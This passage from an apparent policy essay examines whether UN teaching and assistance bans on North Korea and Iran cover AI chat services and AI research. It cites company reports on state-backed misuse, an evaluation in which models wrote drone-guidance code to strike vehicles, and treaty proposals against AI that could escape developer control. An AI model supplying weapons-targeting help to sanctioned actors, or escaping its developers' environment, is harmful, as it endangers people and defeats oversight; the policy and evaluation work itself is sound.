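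It is doubtful that this counts as cooperation under paragraph 11. Buying an hour of programming is closer to an ordinary purchase than to joint research, and the company does not know that the worker is state-sponsored. The case for calling it cooperation is stronger if he joins a team for a year, attends its meetings and helps design the model. By then he is doing what a research partner does, and the Council did not limit the paragraph to foreign partners who know whom the worker represents. Canada would still have to learn whom he represents before it could suspend the work.

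How much knowledge a job transfers depends more on its length and depth than on its legal name. A worker who only labels pictures learns little, but one with access to the company's code, training methods and unreleased weights can copy them in an afternoon. A sanctions rule based on income treats both workers alike, and an employer's identity checks would do more to stop the second.

### Can a chat service teach?

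An AI chat service can explain how a rocket nozzle works, set exercises, find the mistake in the user's answer and explain the point again with a simpler example. This would plainly be teaching if a human tutor did it, and the Council did not specify in its teaching ban that the teacher must be a person.

The purpose of the ban favors covering AI teaching that resembles a course, such as weeks of exercises fitted to one user, because the user gains the same skill whether a person or an AI system corrects his work. The argument against covering AI is that the Council was thinking of courses and instructors in 2016, and that nobody would say a search engine or a textbook teaches in the sense of the resolution. This argument is stronger for a single answer about nozzle flow, which resembles a page in a textbook.

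It is harder to determine where AI teaching takes place than whether it counts as teaching. When the user is in Pyongyang and the servers are in Ireland, the location is as unclear as it was for the live seminar from Lisbon. The teacher's nationality settled that case, but an AI system has no nationality, and it is debatable whether the company that runs it counts as a national.

The 2006 assistance ban fits better than the teaching ban, because it includes technical advice and applies to transfers "from" a state's territory. Advice on balancing a centrifuge rotor that reaches Pyongyang from a data center in Ireland is probably banned, whether it comes from an engineer or a chat service. The assistance ban does not cover general lessons in fluid dynamics, which relate to no listed item. Only the teaching ban could cover those, and whether it does is uncertain. For Iran, the restored ban on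 missile-related assistance, if valid, would cover a chat service's technical advice on nuclear-capable missiles.

If the user downloads a model and runs it on his own computer in Pyongyang, no foreign territory or company is involved when he asks it questions. The bans on teaching and assistance then have nobody to bind, so the outcome depends on the rules about the model's weights.

American companies have reported several times on North Korean and Iranian use of their services. Fortune (2025) and TechTarget describe a Google report on such use of its Gemini models. Iranian hacking and propaganda groups were the heaviest users. North Korean groups looked into malware, cryptocurrency, the South Korean military and South Korea's nuclear power plants. The interest in power plants came from hackers researching targets and is no sign that anyone was learning reactor engineering. Google's researchers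 also called such models a "learning and productivity tool" for less skilled actors. That is closer to the concern behind the teaching ban, although the skill was hacking. In a later report covering the end of 2025, Google said that government-backed groups from both countries relied on language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing deceptive e-mails.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported conventional weapons cases for the first time in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Users had tried to develop software for arms such as missiles, armed drones and bombs, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context points to the Houthis, an Iran-backed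 militia. None was in North Korea or Iran. Basu (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that a separate Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces.

These reports cover only what the companies detected and chose to publish, and careful users hide their location. The reports are decent evidence that state-backed groups use the services, but weak evidence of how much missile engineering anyone has learned from using them. Neither company has publicly described a North Korean using its models to learn nuclear or missile work.

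A model can do some of the work itself, so teaching may be the wrong thing to look for. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers asked models to write software that steers a small simulated drone into a vehicle. The model had twelve simulated launches per trial. After each one, it received the flight track, sensor data and camera pictures, and could revise its code.

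Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47 percent. The rates for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, were 15 and 1.6 percent. No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic warned that a simulation cannot replace tests with real hardware and that access to materials remains an important constraint. The company has also added filters to block this kind of use.

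A North Korean engineer who received the code for a guidance program would not have learned how to write one, so the teaching ban would not cover the transfer. The assistance ban would cover it, because that ban includes "services", provided that the work related to a covered weapon. An attack drone is covered even if it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, because the arms embargo on North Korea now extends to all arms and related technical help, as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team explains.

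### Proposals to restrict AI research itself

All these measures concern two countries and their weapons. Some groups want international limits on AI research everywhere, because they fear developers will build a system nobody can control. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap how much computing developers use to train a model and would track the chips. It would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

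*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, focuses more on what a finished system can do. It would forbid, for example, AI systems that can improve other AI systems or escape the environment their developers run them in. This would leave scientists freer to study and publish, but much of the dangerous knowledge may already exist by the time the ban applies. The institute's draft would intervene earlier, but it would have to specify which ordinary research to prohibit.

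Drawing that line would raise the same problem as the phrase "could contribute" in the UN texts, because a method that halves the cost of training helps a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one. The Security Council could at least limit its ban to one nationality and a list of subjects, but a worldwide treaty would need a definition precise enough for any doctoral supervisor to apply, and someone would have to revise it as the field changed.

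The usual objection to such limits, that AI knowledge is too widely held and too openly published to contain, is partly right. According to the 38 North figures, researchers in 160 countries have written 2.5 million papers that may involve AI. If so, no treaty can contain the basic methods. But that count includes routine statistics, and it doesn't measure how many people can train one of the most capable models. Much of that skill is tacit, and companies do not publish all of their methods, so a limit on new research could still slow the spread of what only a few teams know.

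North Korea's experience also counts against the simple form of the objection. Its scientists can obtain much of the published literature, but the country produced few papers and the head of its leading AI institute still wanted to send people abroad, so reading was evidently not enough. The shortages Yun identified suggest that a lack of chips and electricity holds the country back at least as much as a lack of expertise. This supports combining limits on research with limits on computing, as the institute's draft does. Downloadable models weaken both kinds of limit because they give users the results of other people's research and training without the need for their own experts or data center.

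A worldwide research limit would probably be harder to enforce than the UN bans have been. China was both North Korea's main partner in AI research and the government responsible for checking most of it, and roughly 70 joint papers appeared in seven years. Under a worldwide limit, the United States and China would each have to police their own leading laboratories, whose scientists know the subject better than any inspector and have a strong incentive to argue that their work falls outside the definition.
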